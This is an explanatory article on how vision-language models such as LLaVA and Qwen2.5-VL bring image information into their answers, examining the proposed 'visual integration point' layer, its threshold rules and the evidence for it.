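# The layer at which a vision-language model begins to use the image for its answer

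## How does an image enter a language model?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. A user gives it a photo and a question, and it writes an answer one word at a time. Most of the computation happens in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which takes a list of vectors and outputs a slightly altered list. The layers process image and text together. Researchers want to know how far up the stack the image begins to influence the answer. Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, proposed that each model has one layer where this begins, the "visual integration point". Other groups report a band of layers, several stages, or a route that changes with the question.

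Much of the evidence comes from LLaVA, a family of openly available models with a simple design. As an example, this section follows a photo of a green banana through a LLaVA model that is asked, "What colour is the banana?"

### From photo to image tokens

A LLaVA-style model consists of an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The survey *Efficient Inference for Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual layout. The image encoder in LLaVA-1.5 is CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023).

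*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The model crops the banana photo to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches, in 24 rows of 24. CLIP, the image encoder, turns each patch into a vector. Inside the encoder, each patch's vector can take in information from every other patch, so the vector for a piece of banana skin already contains some information about the table under the fruit. The encoder has 24 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), and much of the visual processing is done before the language model starts.

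The connector then lengthens each vector to match those the language model uses for words. In the larger version of LLaVA-1.5, each vector goes from 1,024 numbers to 5,120, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024). The connector in LLaVA-1.5 is a two-layer network, while the original LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix. In the first stage of training, they adjusted only that matrix and left the encoder and the language model unchanged, so the connector had to learn to produce vectors that an existing language model could use.

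The image enters the language model as 576 image tokens, each a position in the input sequence that carries the features of one image patch. The model handles these tokens like any other entries in the sequence, but they do not correspond to words. Neo and colleagues point out that decoding an image token through the vocabulary before the language model has processed it yields nothing meaningful, so no token for "banana" or "green" enters with the photo.

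The tokenizer splits the question into a handful of text tokens, and the model looks up a vector for each in a table. The full sequence consists of the image tokens, then the question tokens, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the last token of that marker. Text makes up only a small part of the sequence. Zhang, Ji and colleagues put the number of image tokens in current models at 576 to more than 4,000.

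### Hidden states and the running sum

Each layer updates the vector at every position. The vector that represents one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the update for token i at layer l as

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where a is the output of the layer's attention step and f the output of a small feed-forward network. The layer only adds. It never swaps the old vector for a new one, although an addition can cancel something that an earlier layer put there.

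The feed-forward network works on each token separately. Attention is the only operation in the stack that moves information between tokens, which it does by mixing their vectors. This makes many of the experiments possible, because researchers can stop image information from reaching a word by blocking attention connections alone.

LLaVA-1.5-7B, the smaller version, has 32 layers. Written out for the last token, N, the sum is

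h(N, 32) = h(N, 0) + [a(N, 1) + f(N, 1)] + … + [a(N, 32) + f(N, 32)]

The starting vector h(N, 0) stands for a piece of the turn marker and is the same for every photo and question, so any information about bananas or colour has to arrive through the 32 attention terms. After layer 32, the model multiplies h(N, 32) by an output matrix to get a score for every word in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If "Green" has the highest probability, the answer starts with "Green".

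### The causal mask

Attention in a language model reaches backwards only. The weight that token i gives to token j is

w(i, j) = exp(s(i, j) + M(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k) + M(i, k))

where s is a match score that the model computes from the two hidden states. M is the causal mask: 0 if j is token i itself or an earlier token, minus infinity if j comes later. Since exp(−∞) is 0, later tokens get no weight at all.

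Text models need the mask because they learn by predicting the next word and must not have access to it in advance. In *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference*, Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025) object to vision-language models inheriting the mask unchanged, because a picture has no reading order. When they let image tokens attend to the text after them, the score on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photos, rose from 32.0 to 38.5. The score on OCR-VQA, a similar test, rose only from 22.5 to 23.0.

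The standard mask lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so when the image comes first, its tokens can't attend to the question. Every layer applies the same mask, so no information about the question reaches the image tokens through later layers either. At any given layer, the hidden states of the banana image's 576 tokens are the same whether the user asks for the colour or the number of bananas. Any step that singles out colour has to happen at the question tokens or at later ones.

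Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, checked this by comparing image tokens' hidden states with those from a run on the image alone. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The average was 0.91 when the question came after the image, and they attributed the difference from 1 to the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the image. When the question came first, the average fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 for the most affected patches. Putting the question first gave worse answers in four of the five models they tested, by 8.1 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B on a demanding set of paired questions, even though this order lets the question shape how the model represents the image. Most developers recommend putting the image first.

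Every question token comes after all 576 image tokens, so it can attend to the whole image from layer 1. The softmax gives each image token some weight, because the exponential of a finite number is never zero. Replacing the green banana with a yellow one therefore changes the last token's hidden state after layer 1, if only slightly. In every model of this design, even an untrained one, layer 1 is the first layer where text tokens can attend to the image.

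The last layer is just as uninformative. Only the last token's hidden state reaches the output matrix, so it must already contain whatever the image contributes to the first word. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) note in *Believing Is Seeing* that information must therefore cross from the image tokens to the last token somewhere in the model. Experiments can show where this crossing happens and how sharp it is. Since access to the image is a given, they have to test when the model uses it.

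### The language prior

A green banana is a useful test because the text alone suggests another answer. The language model inside LLaVA, which makes up more than 95% of the parameters of LLaVA-1.5-7B, learned from a vast amount of writing in which bananas are yellow. A model's language prior is the answer it leans towards from text alone, whatever the image shows. Long and colleagues also illustrate this with a banana, noting that a model shown a green one may confidently answer "yellow".

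Researchers measure the prior with a blind run, in which the model answers the same question without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem of guessing without the image to work from 2017, when systems for answering questions about pictures did well on the question text alone. How much a model can guess depends heavily on the questions. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models choosing from listed options scored 49–60% without the image and 57–94% with it. In tests by Singla and colleagues, six open models answering ordinary benchmark questions scored only 5–9% without the image and 40–69% with it.

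When the image conflicts with the prior, the image often wins, but not reliably. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured everyday objects and asked three models questions such as "What color is this strawberry?" All three gave the colour in the picture more than 80% of the time. The picture could also mislead them. When shown a blue strawberry and asked what colour *most* strawberries are, they gave the usual colour less than half the time. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports much lower accuracy on objects in unexpected colours, around 30% for most models. Golovanevsky and colleagues used single objects on a white background, which may account for part of the gap. Vankadaru and DuTell used pictures that defy common sense, keeping only those for which the model preferred the usual answer without seeing the picture. When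 shown the pictures, the eleven models they tested preferred the image's answer 64–82% of the time.

These failures matter because they are hard to spot. "Yellow" is as fluent as "green", so a user who cannot see the photo cannot tell that the model ignored it. Such answers are one form of hallucination, in which a model makes statements that the image does not support. The surveys that *BTS* (2026) cites name over-reliance on language priors as a leading cause. *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (2025) traces the problem to the pretrained language model at the core of the system. Vankadaru and DuTell add that priors fail in the cases where people most need a correct answer, such as an abnormal finding in a scan or a strange obstacle on the road.

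Knowing the layer would help with diagnosis. If the greenness never reaches the last token, the fault is in the transfer. If it reaches the last token but later layers override it, a better encoder will not help. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that this second failure does occur. The study examined counting questions about altered pictures that Qwen models had answered with the familiar number instead of the correct one. In 49.8% of these cases for the 3-billion-parameter model, and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model, a classifier could read the correct count from the last token at a middle layer with more than 50% confidence, before the familiar number replaced it.

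### Three senses of "used"

The claim that a model uses the image at layer l can mean three things, and much disagreement in this literature comes from conflating them.

Saying that an image enters a language model at layer l can mean that image content is *readable* there, so that someone with access to the hidden states after that layer could tell, for example, that a banana in the image is green. Researchers test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from one layer's hidden states, or with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate hidden state to see which words score highest.

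Saying that a model begins to use the image at a certain layer can mean that image content moves at that layer from the image tokens to the question tokens or the last token. Attention knockout tests this by blocking chosen tokens from attending to others at chosen layers and measuring the effect on the answer. It detects only transfers that affect the answer.

It can also mean that the answer depends on what happens there. In activation patching, researchers replace hidden states in one run with those from another, such as a run with a yellow banana, and check whether the answer changes to match. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) notes that patching a component tests whether it is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while removing it tests whether it is necessary.

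Long and colleagues base their proposal on a comparison with a blind run, one without the image. This comparison is closest to a measure of readability. It shows how much the image has changed the last token's hidden state at a given layer, but not whether the answer depends on that change.

Image information can be readable from a model's hidden states without reliably affecting its answer. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a Qwen model on rendered scenes where an object's height in the picture gives a misleading hint about its distance. A probe on the objects' hidden states got the depth right in 99.0% of cases, but the model answered correctly in 42.8%. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) found image properties readable at several layers, then swapped hidden states between runs. The swaps shifted the answer accordingly in early and middle layers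 but less consistently near the top, a decline that a probe alone would not have revealed.

A layer number is also of little use unless the token is specified. A banana's greenness may be readable at the image tokens from the start but at the last token only much later. Replacing all 576 image tokens with those of a yellow banana before layer 1 is equivalent to running the model on the yellow banana, so it can't show where the answer is determined.

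### Relative depth and other designs

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers and the larger version has 40, so layer 20 is proportionally deeper in the smaller model. Researchers therefore often give relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the model's total number of layers. Layer 20 has a relative depth of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.50 in the larger. This measure assumes that models of different sizes do the same processing at the same relative depth. That is plausible within a model family but less so between different designs, partly because the count leaves out the encoder's layers.

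In cross-attention models such as Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, text tokens attend to the image through separate attention layers inserted at chosen depths, and no image tokens enter the sequence. Natively multimodal models such as Gemma-4-12B take in image patches directly, without a separate vision encoder. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) found that simple visual cues were only weakly readable at Gemma-4-12B's input and that readability peaked around layer 9 of the language model. Gemma's early layers do work that CLIP does in LLaVA, so the same relative depth in the two models may not correspond to the same stage of processing.

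## How is the layer where the image starts to matter defined?

Long and colleagues call the layer where the image starts to matter the visual integration point. From this layer on, the model draws on the image to work out the answer to the particular question. In earlier layers, on their account, it processes the photo and question in a general way, and the two barely interact, so it has "seen" the image but not yet "used" it. The distinction is needed because an image can affect the model's hidden states from the start. In a LLaVA model, the photo of a green banana alters the last token's hidden state from layer 1 on.

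The visual integration point is the layer where adding a photo to the prompt begins to shift the last token's hidden state more for questions that need the photo than for questions that don't, a difference that lasts through the later layers. The definition compares the two kinds of question because a hidden state doesn't directly show whether the model is using the photo. Adding a photo shifts the state whatever the question is, so a shift of the same size for both kinds may reflect only the photo's presence. If the shift is larger for questions that need the photo, some of it presumably has to do with answering them.

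### Two runs of the same question

Long and colleagues run the model twice on each question, once with the image and once blind. They record the last token's hidden state after every layer and call this sequence the "chain-of-embedding". Let v(l) be the hidden state after layer l in the run with the image, and b(l) the one in the blind run. The distance between the runs at layer l is

d(l) = 1 − v(l) · b(l) / (‖v(l)‖ ‖b(l)‖)

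The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, so this is called the cosine distance. It is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2. Doubling the length of either vector does not change the distance.

The method uses the last token's hidden state because the model predicts the next word from it. This works best when the next word is the answer. The reply to an open question might begin with "The", and the hidden state would then have more to do with starting a sentence than with the answer. The experiments therefore used only yes/no and multiple-choice questions, and the models were told to answer directly, without reasoning first.

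The paper's appendix describes the token slightly differently, as the "last generated token". For a one-word answer, this most plausibly means the last position of the prompt, where the model produces the word. If it meant the position of the answer word itself, the two runs would have different words there whenever their answers differed, and the distance on those questions would be large from layer 1. That does not fit the small differences the paper reports in early layers.

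A hidden state is a running sum, so d(12) reflects everything the image has changed up to layer 12, not just what changed at that layer. The distance can also shrink without any loss of image information, for example when a layer adds the same large vector in both runs, which makes the two hidden states point in more similar directions. The calculation covers only the last token, so image information that has reached the word "banana" in the question does not affect the distance until it also reaches the last token.

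Removing the image also shortens the prompt, by 576 tokens in LLaVA-1.5, so the last token has much less to attend to and sits at an earlier position. Part of d(l) comes from this change in length and has nothing to do with the colour of the banana, which is a good reason not to use the distance alone. The change in length affects both kinds of question, so subtracting one group's average distance from the other's should remove most of its effect.

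### Sorting the questions

In principle, a question is vision-dependent if answering it requires the image, and vision-independent if the text is enough. Long and colleagues give the examples of asking whether an artwork has a certain title, which requires the image, and "Is Kobe Bryant a basketball player?", which does not.

The benchmarks do not label which questions depend on the image, so the questions are grouped by how each model answers them. A question is vision-dependent if the model's answer changes when the image is removed, and vision-independent if the answer stays the same. The models run at temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most probable word every time, so a changed answer is not the result of random sampling.

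The groups therefore describe how a model answered a question, which may not match what the question requires. Suppose a model answers "yellow" both with and without the photo of the green banana. The question is then placed in the vision-independent group, even though nobody can know the colour of that banana without looking. If a second model answers "green" when given the photo, the same question is placed in the other group for that model.

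The vision-independent group also includes chance matches, since a model may use the image to arrive at "yes" when its guess without the image was also "yes". Chance matches should be more common when there are only two possible answers, and the group sizes that Long and colleagues list for Qwen2.5-VL-7B fit that expectation. Removing the image changed 23% and 34% of its answers on the two yes/no benchmarks, compared with 55–70% on the four multiple-choice ones. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, so chance matches are probably only part of the explanation. Chance matches raise the average distance of the vision-independent group and make the two groups look more alike than they are.

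Sorting by answers has the opposite effect in the last layers. The two runs on a vision-dependent question end in different words, so their final hidden states must differ, and the sorting nearly guarantees some gap between the groups there.

As a check, Long and colleagues also built a vision-independent group by pairing commonsense questions that need no picture with random photos. They kept the sorting by answers for their main analysis because it gives two groups with similar question formats and lengths.

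### The gap and the threshold

The next step is to average the distances at each layer over each group. Let D_dep(l) be the average for vision-dependent questions and D_ind(l) the average for vision-independent ones. The gap is

G(l) = D_dep(l) − D_ind(l)

The hypothesis of Long and colleagues is that a model with L layers has a layer l*, somewhere from 1 to L − 1, such that

G(l) ≈ 0 for every layer l before l*

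G(l) > τ for every layer l from l* on

Here τ is a positive threshold that can differ between models. In the early layers, both distances may be well above zero as long as they are about equal, which means the image is "seen but not yet used".

In a hypothetical six-layer model, the average distance at layer 1 is 0.012 for vision-dependent questions and 0.010 for the others, a gap of 0.002. At layer 5, the averages are 0.080 and 0.050, a gap of 0.030. The gaps at layers 1 through 6 are 0.002, 0.003, 0.002, 0.004, 0.030 and 0.060. With τ set to 0.01, the visual integration point is layer 5. Any τ from 0.004 to just under 0.030 gives the same result.

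If τ is very low, almost any model meets the condition. With τ at 0.001, every gap in the example exceeds the threshold, so layer 1 qualifies, as it has no earlier layers whose gaps must be near zero. The hypothesis is substantive only if τ is well above the early gaps. The gap then has to rise from near zero to above τ within a single layer, so a model whose gap rose evenly across the layers would have no visual integration point. The definition doesn't specify how sharp the rise must be, because it gives no number for "near zero" and no rule for setting τ.

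The condition concerns averages over many questions. The distance for one particular question can start to rise several layers earlier or later than l*.

### Choosing the layer by eye or by rule

In their main analysis, Long and colleagues chose the layer by eye. For each model, they plotted the two average distances against layer number and looked for where the curves begin to diverge. They chose layer 18 of 28 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and layer 9 of 32 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. They acknowledge that these choices may not be optimal, but expect the best layer to be nearby.

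Long and colleagues also offer an automatic rule for when inspecting every plot is impractical. In the first version of their paper, from September 2025, they chose the first layer where the gap reached a fixed multiple of the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the distances divided by their mean. The February 2026 revision replaced this with a rule that compares each layer with the ones before it.

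The newer rule first divides the gap by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary if one drew a fresh sample of questions:

s(l) = √( σ_dep(l)² / n_dep + σ_ind(l)² / n_ind )

r(l) = G(l) / s(l)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the distances within a group and n is the number of questions in it. With 200 questions in each group and a standard deviation of 0.02 in both, the standard error is 0.002. The ratio r(l) works like the statistic in a t-test, since it gives the size of the gap relative to the noise in it. The rule then selects the first layer for which

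r(l) ≥ 2 × [r(1) + … + r(l − 1)] / (l − 1)

In words, the ratio must be at least twice its average over all earlier layers. The user can change the factor of 2. The final layer is not eligible, and neither is layer 1, which has no earlier layers to compare with.

The table applies the rule to the six-layer example, with a standard error of 0.002 at every layer.

| Layer | Gap | Ratio | Twice the average of earlier ratios | Condition met? |
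|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.003 | 1.5 | 2.00 | No |
| 3 | 0.002 | 1 | 2.50 | No |
| 4 | 0.004 | 2 | 2.33 | No |
| 5 | 0.030 | 15 | 2.75 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.060 | 30 | – | Final layer, not eligible |

The rule selects layer 5, as most people would after a glance at the gaps. If the gap at layer 4 were 0.005 instead of 0.004, its ratio would be 2.5, which is more than 2.33, and the rule would select layer 4, even though the big jump would still be at layer 5. The change is half a standard error, so a different sample of questions could produce it.

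The rule is especially sensitive to small changes in the early layers because it has little to compare them with. If the gap at layer 1 were 0.001 instead of 0.002, layer 1's ratio would be 0.5. Layer 2's ratio of 1.5 would then exceed the threshold of 1.0, and the rule would stop there.

The newer rule partly avoids a weakness of ordinary significance tests. With enough questions, even a tiny gap becomes statistically significant, so a test at a fixed level would tend to pick earlier layers as the sample grows. Under the newer rule, four times as many questions with the same gaps and standard deviations would double every ratio. This would double both sides of the comparison, so the selected layer would stay the same.

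The definition requires the gap to persist, but the rule doesn't check whether it does. If the gap is 0.005 at layer 4 and falls back to its starting level of 0.002 at layer 5, the rule still selects layer 4.

Negative gaps cause a worse problem. Doubling a negative number lowers it, so a run of steady negative ratios always meets the condition. Suppose the first three gaps are −0.002, −0.003 and −0.002, meaning that removing the image makes slightly more difference on the vision-independent questions. The ratios are −1, −1.5 and −1. At layer 2 the threshold is twice −1, or −2, and −1.5 is above it, so the rule selects layer 2 even though the gap there has the wrong sign. Long and colleagues found negative gaps for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the layers before the integration point when they used the commonsense questions with random photos as their vision-independent group.

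Choosing by eye avoids these mistakes, since a person looking at the whole curve would notice a brief bump or a reversed gap, but two people may choose different layers. In Long and colleagues' comparison, the layers chosen by the rule and by eye were up to four apart.

### Total visual integration

The visual integration point belongs to a model. Long and colleagues also wanted a score for a single question, to show how strongly the model relied on its language prior when answering it. Their score, total visual integration, is the average distance between the two runs from the visual integration point to the final layer:

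TVI = [d(l*) + d(l* + 1) + … + d(L)] / (L − l* + 1)

A low score means that the later layers represent the question in much the same way with and without the image, and the paper treats this as a sign of a strong language prior. Its example is the banana question, which the model answers "Yellow" with a low score. Once l* is fixed for a model, the score can be computed from just the two runs on a given question, without the correct answer.

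In the six-layer example, suppose one question has distances of 0.06, 0.10 and 0.20 at layers 4 to 6. Its score is (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15 if the visual integration point is layer 5, and (0.06 + 0.10 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.12 if the point is layer 4. So the small change in the gap that moved the automatic rule from layer 5 to layer 4 lowers this question's score by a fifth, even though the question's distances are the same. Scores are comparable only if they use the same starting layer. Ranking questions within one model is safer, because a change of starting layer affects all of them.

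The score uses the distance for a single question without subtracting a baseline. It therefore includes any effect that merely adding 576 extra tokens has on the last token, which largely cancels out in the gap between groups. A question whose answer has nothing to do with the photo will still score above zero, and there is no fixed threshold below which the model can be said to have ignored the image.

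Long and colleagues point out that a model may draw heavily on the image, and so get a high score, but still answer wrongly, for instance when the object in question is tiny or partly hidden. It may also answer an easy question correctly with a low score, because the text was enough.

They tried giving more weight to layers where the distances vary more from question to question. This tracked correct answers only marginally better than the plain average, which they kept.

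### The gap as a measure of surprise

Long and colleagues also interpret the gap using information theory, which defines the surprise of an outcome as −log p, where p is the outcome's probability or probability density. Rarer outcomes are therefore more surprising.

Imagine someone who knows only the blind run's hidden state, b, and has to guess the hidden state in the run with the image. The guess takes the form of a bell curve centred on b, with a variance of 1 in every direction. Under this curve, the surprise at the actual hidden state v is

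−log p̂(v) = ½‖v − b‖² + constant

Apart from the constant, this is half the squared Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between the two vectors. The average distance over a group of questions is then the average surprise. A standard identity splits average surprise into two parts. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how badly the guess fits the true distribution of hidden states. The other is the entropy (H) of the true distribution, which measures how spread out it is. Subtracting one group from the other gives

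G(l) = KL(p_dep ‖ p̂) − KL(p_ind ‖ p̂) + H(p_dep) − H(p_ind)

On this reading, the gap is large when a guess based on the blind run works much worse for vision-dependent questions than for the others. That fits the idea that the blind run represents what the model predicts from text alone.

The equation assumes squared Euclidean distance, but the experiments mainly use cosine distance. For vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so a similar argument might work for hidden states rescaled to that length. The theorem does not cover that case, and real hidden states vary in length. The derivation also treats p̂ as a single curve for a whole group, although its centre, b, changes with every question.

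Even if we accept these steps, the equation holds at every layer of any model, so it offers a way to interpret the gap but no reason to expect a sudden rise at one layer. The entropy difference, H(p_dep) − H(p_ind), which Long and colleagues call a constant, is constant only within a layer, because each layer has its own distribution of hidden states. The gap can therefore grow from one layer to the next just because the hidden states for vision-dependent questions become more varied, even if the guess from the blind run fits them no worse than before.

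## How strong is the evidence for such a layer?

The definition of the visual integration point doesn't guarantee that real models have one, so the evidence must come from experiments. In a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Long and colleagues reported finding a visual integration point in all 60 combinations of ten openly available models and six benchmarks.

The experiments are good evidence that the later layers matter most, but much weaker evidence that the image's influence begins at a single layer.

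### The chosen layers

Four of the benchmarks, MME, MMBench, MMStar and MMMU, test general understanding of pictures. The other two, VLind-Bench and ViLP, target the language prior. VLind-Bench describes scenes that contradict common knowledge, such as the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. ViLP, which Luo and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, pairs each question with three images. The text alone suggests the right answer for one image, but the other two require looking at the picture. Long and colleagues used the third image for each question. As used here, MME and VLind-Bench have yes/no questions. The others are multiple-choice and range from 300 questions (ViLP) to 4,377 (MMBench).

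The table shows the layers chosen by eye for nine of the ten models and for two larger versions of Gemma-3. It lists no layer for the tenth model, InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B.

| Model | Chosen layer | Number of layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 9 | 32 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 12 | 40 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B | 12 | 32 | 0.38 |
| Eagle2.5-8B | 15 | 28 | 0.54 |
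| LLaVA-OV-Qwen2-7B | 15 | 28 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26 | 48 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 35 | 62 | 0.56 |
| InternVL3-8B | 16 | 28 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 20 | 34 | 0.59 |
| SmolVLM | 15 | 24 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18 | 28 | 0.64 |

The relative depths range from 0.28 to 0.64, with none between 0.38 and 0.54, so vision-language models do not start to use the image at a common depth. Two of the values are uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives different layer counts, 30 for Gemma-3-4B and 32 for InternVL3-8B, which would put their points at 0.67 and 0.50.

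The layer varied little between benchmarks within each model. On the three benchmarks that Long and colleagues discuss in detail, the transition came at around layers 18–20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 20–22 in Gemma-3-4B. They conclude that the layer depends on the model, not the dataset. The estimates seem accurate to within a few layers at best. The table lists layer 9 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but a separate analysis of LLaVA-1.5 during training found the transition at around layer 12.

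The curves also differ in shape between models. In Gemma-3-4B, the distance between the two runs stays flat for many layers and then climbs steeply. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it grows fairly smoothly, peaks in the middle-to-late layers and then falls. This smooth growth does not contradict the hypothesis, which is about the gap between the two groups of questions, but it makes the choice of layer more subjective. In SmolVLM, that gap is less pronounced, which Long and colleagues attribute to the model's limited capacity.

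### Does the score track correct answers?

If a model uses the image in its later layers, the distance between the runs in those layers should predict whether it correctly answers questions that need the image. Long and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures rank the questions in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on VLind-Bench, the average distance over the layers before the point had a correlation of 0.15 with correct answers, while the average from the point on (total visual integration) had a correlation of 0.72. This is the strongest result in the paper. The difference was smaller for Gemma-3-4B, where the correlation was 0.47 before the point and 0.72 from the point on.

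They also compared total visual integration with two simpler measures: the last token's attention to the image and the distance between the runs at the final layer alone. The table gives each measure's correlation with correct answers.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VLind-Bench | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ViLP | InternVL3-8B, VLind-Bench | InternVL3-8B, ViLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total visual integration | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
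| Attention to the image | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Final-layer distance | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.56 |

Total visual integration came first in all four cases, although for InternVL3-8B on ViLP the final layer alone did practically as well.

The comparison with attention is slightly unfair because the attention measure averages over every layer, including those before the point. Still, two findings give good reason to distrust attention as a measure of how much a model uses the image. Long and colleagues found that when the language prior was strong, attention could concentrate on a small, irrelevant part of the image. Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, trained models that differed only in how the image enters the language model. Two of the designs distributed attention similarly across the layers, yet one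 consistently gave better answers.

Other results are consistent with what the score is meant to measure. Scores were lower on ViLP, which has misleading questions, than on MMBench. They were much higher for the prompt "Describe the image in detail" than for questions designed to mislead. Some correct answers on ViLP had low scores, but the model could answer many of those questions without the image, from leaked knowledge or a lucky guess.

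But VLind-Bench has a drawback as a test of the score. Long and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn each statement about a picture into a question with the answer "yes", so the model is correct exactly when it answers yes. Without a picture, the sensible answer to "Is the Statue of Liberty holding a sword?" is no. If the model usually answers no without the picture, being correct is almost the same as changing the answer, and the correlation mostly shows that hidden states differ more when answers differ. This is an inference from how the questions were built, and its strength depends on how often the model did answer no without the picture. ViLP has a milder form of the problem, since its text favours a wrong answer and the model has to depart from that answer to be correct.

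The overlap can't fully explain the correlation. If the correlation only reflected changed answers, the distance at the final layer, which determines the answer, should correlate at least as well as the average. But its correlation was only 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on VLind-Bench. The layers leading up to the answer therefore contain information that the final distance doesn't capture.

### Two tests that change the model

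Most of this evidence is correlational, but Long and colleagues also ran two tests in which they changed the model's behaviour. In one, they applied PAI, an existing method for reducing hallucination by boosting attention to the image while the model runs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score rose from 0.038 to 0.144, and its accuracy rose from 50.00% to 52.33%. They don't name the benchmark beside these figures. If it was ViLP, which has 300 questions, the accuracy gain equals seven more correct answers.

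The rise in the score is almost automatic because boosting attention to the image adds more image content to the last token. The blind run has no image tokens to boost, so the two runs should move apart whether or not the extra content is useful. The test confirms that the score responds to the image's influence. But accuracy rose only slightly when the score nearly quadrupled, so a much higher score need not mean much better answers.

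In the other test, they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with an extra term that rewards a high score:

loss = −log p(correct response) − 0.03 × TVI

Training used 60,000 random examples, about a tenth of the usual training set. On MME, the perception score rose from 1,369.75 to 1,400.44 and the reasoning score from 298.21 to 321.43, gains of about 2% and 8%. Adding a term that rewards a larger difference between the runs therefore seems to help the model. But the experiment only compared training with and without that term, so starting the average at layer 5 or 20 might have worked just as well as starting it at the chosen layer.

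Neither test intervenes at the proposed layer. Showing that a model begins to use the image at layer 18 would require blocking or replacing image information at particular layers and checking whether the answer changes.

### What the sorting builds in

Sorting the questions by whether removing the image changed the answer nearly guarantees a gap between the two groups at the final layer. Hidden states are running sums, so a large difference at that layer has usually built up over several layers.

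Even if the image's influence grew steadily through the model, with no special layer, selecting the questions whose answers changed would still tend to select those with large differences near the top of the stack. The two curves would then separate somewhere below the top, so a late gap is weak evidence for the hypothesis. The layer where the gap opens, and how abruptly it opens, could support it.

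Even if the gap opens abruptly, there are two possible explanations. The layer may be where the model brings in the image, or it may be where the model settles on an answer, whatever the answer is based on. Running the same calculation on a text-only task could help distinguish them. The model would answer each question with and without a helpful sentence of context, and the questions would again be grouped by whether the answer changed. If the gap opened at the same layer as before, the visual integration point would have little to do with processing images in particular.

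Long and colleagues also removed the text instead of the image, and the curves for the two groups then barely differed. As they point out, a model given no question has nothing to answer, so its hidden states are not really comparable with those of a normal run. The result doesn't settle which explanation is right.

Their control experiment with commonsense questions and random photos is more helpful, because it does not sort questions by the model's answers. The commonsense questions came from CommonsenseQA, a text-only set, and the vision-dependent ones from MME, MMBench and VLind-Bench. The commonsense questions had a significantly lower average score. The sorting therefore does not explain on its own the late difference between questions that need the image and questions that don't.

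The control gives less support to the other half of the hypothesis, that the early gap is about zero, because the gap was negative in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Long and colleagues interpret this as a sign that early distances are unrelated to meaningful use of the image. They may well be right, but a negative gap also means that the early layers process the two groups differently. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor in such cases and instead use a looser condition, that the gap stays above some positive value from a certain layer on.

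Differences in format and length between the control's two groups may have caused the negative gap. If so, they could also have moved the layer where the gap turns positive.

### A good score does not fix the layer

For Gemma-3-4B, Long and colleagues picked layer 20 by eye, while their automatic rule gave layer 16. The scores from the two layers correlated almost equally with correct answers, at 0.7970 and 0.7973. For InternVL3-8B, they picked layer 16 by eye, while the rule gave layer 17 when applied to MMBench and layer 20 when applied to ViLP. The correlations were 0.571 for layer 16, 0.575 for layer 17 and 0.595 for layer 20, so the layer furthest from their choice by eye did slightly better.

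They present this as evidence that the method is robust, and it does show that the score is robust. It also means that the score's success is weak evidence of where the image's influence begins. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the questions. If the distances at layers 16 to 19 are small and similar for all questions, including them lowers every score by roughly the same proportion and leaves the order almost unchanged.

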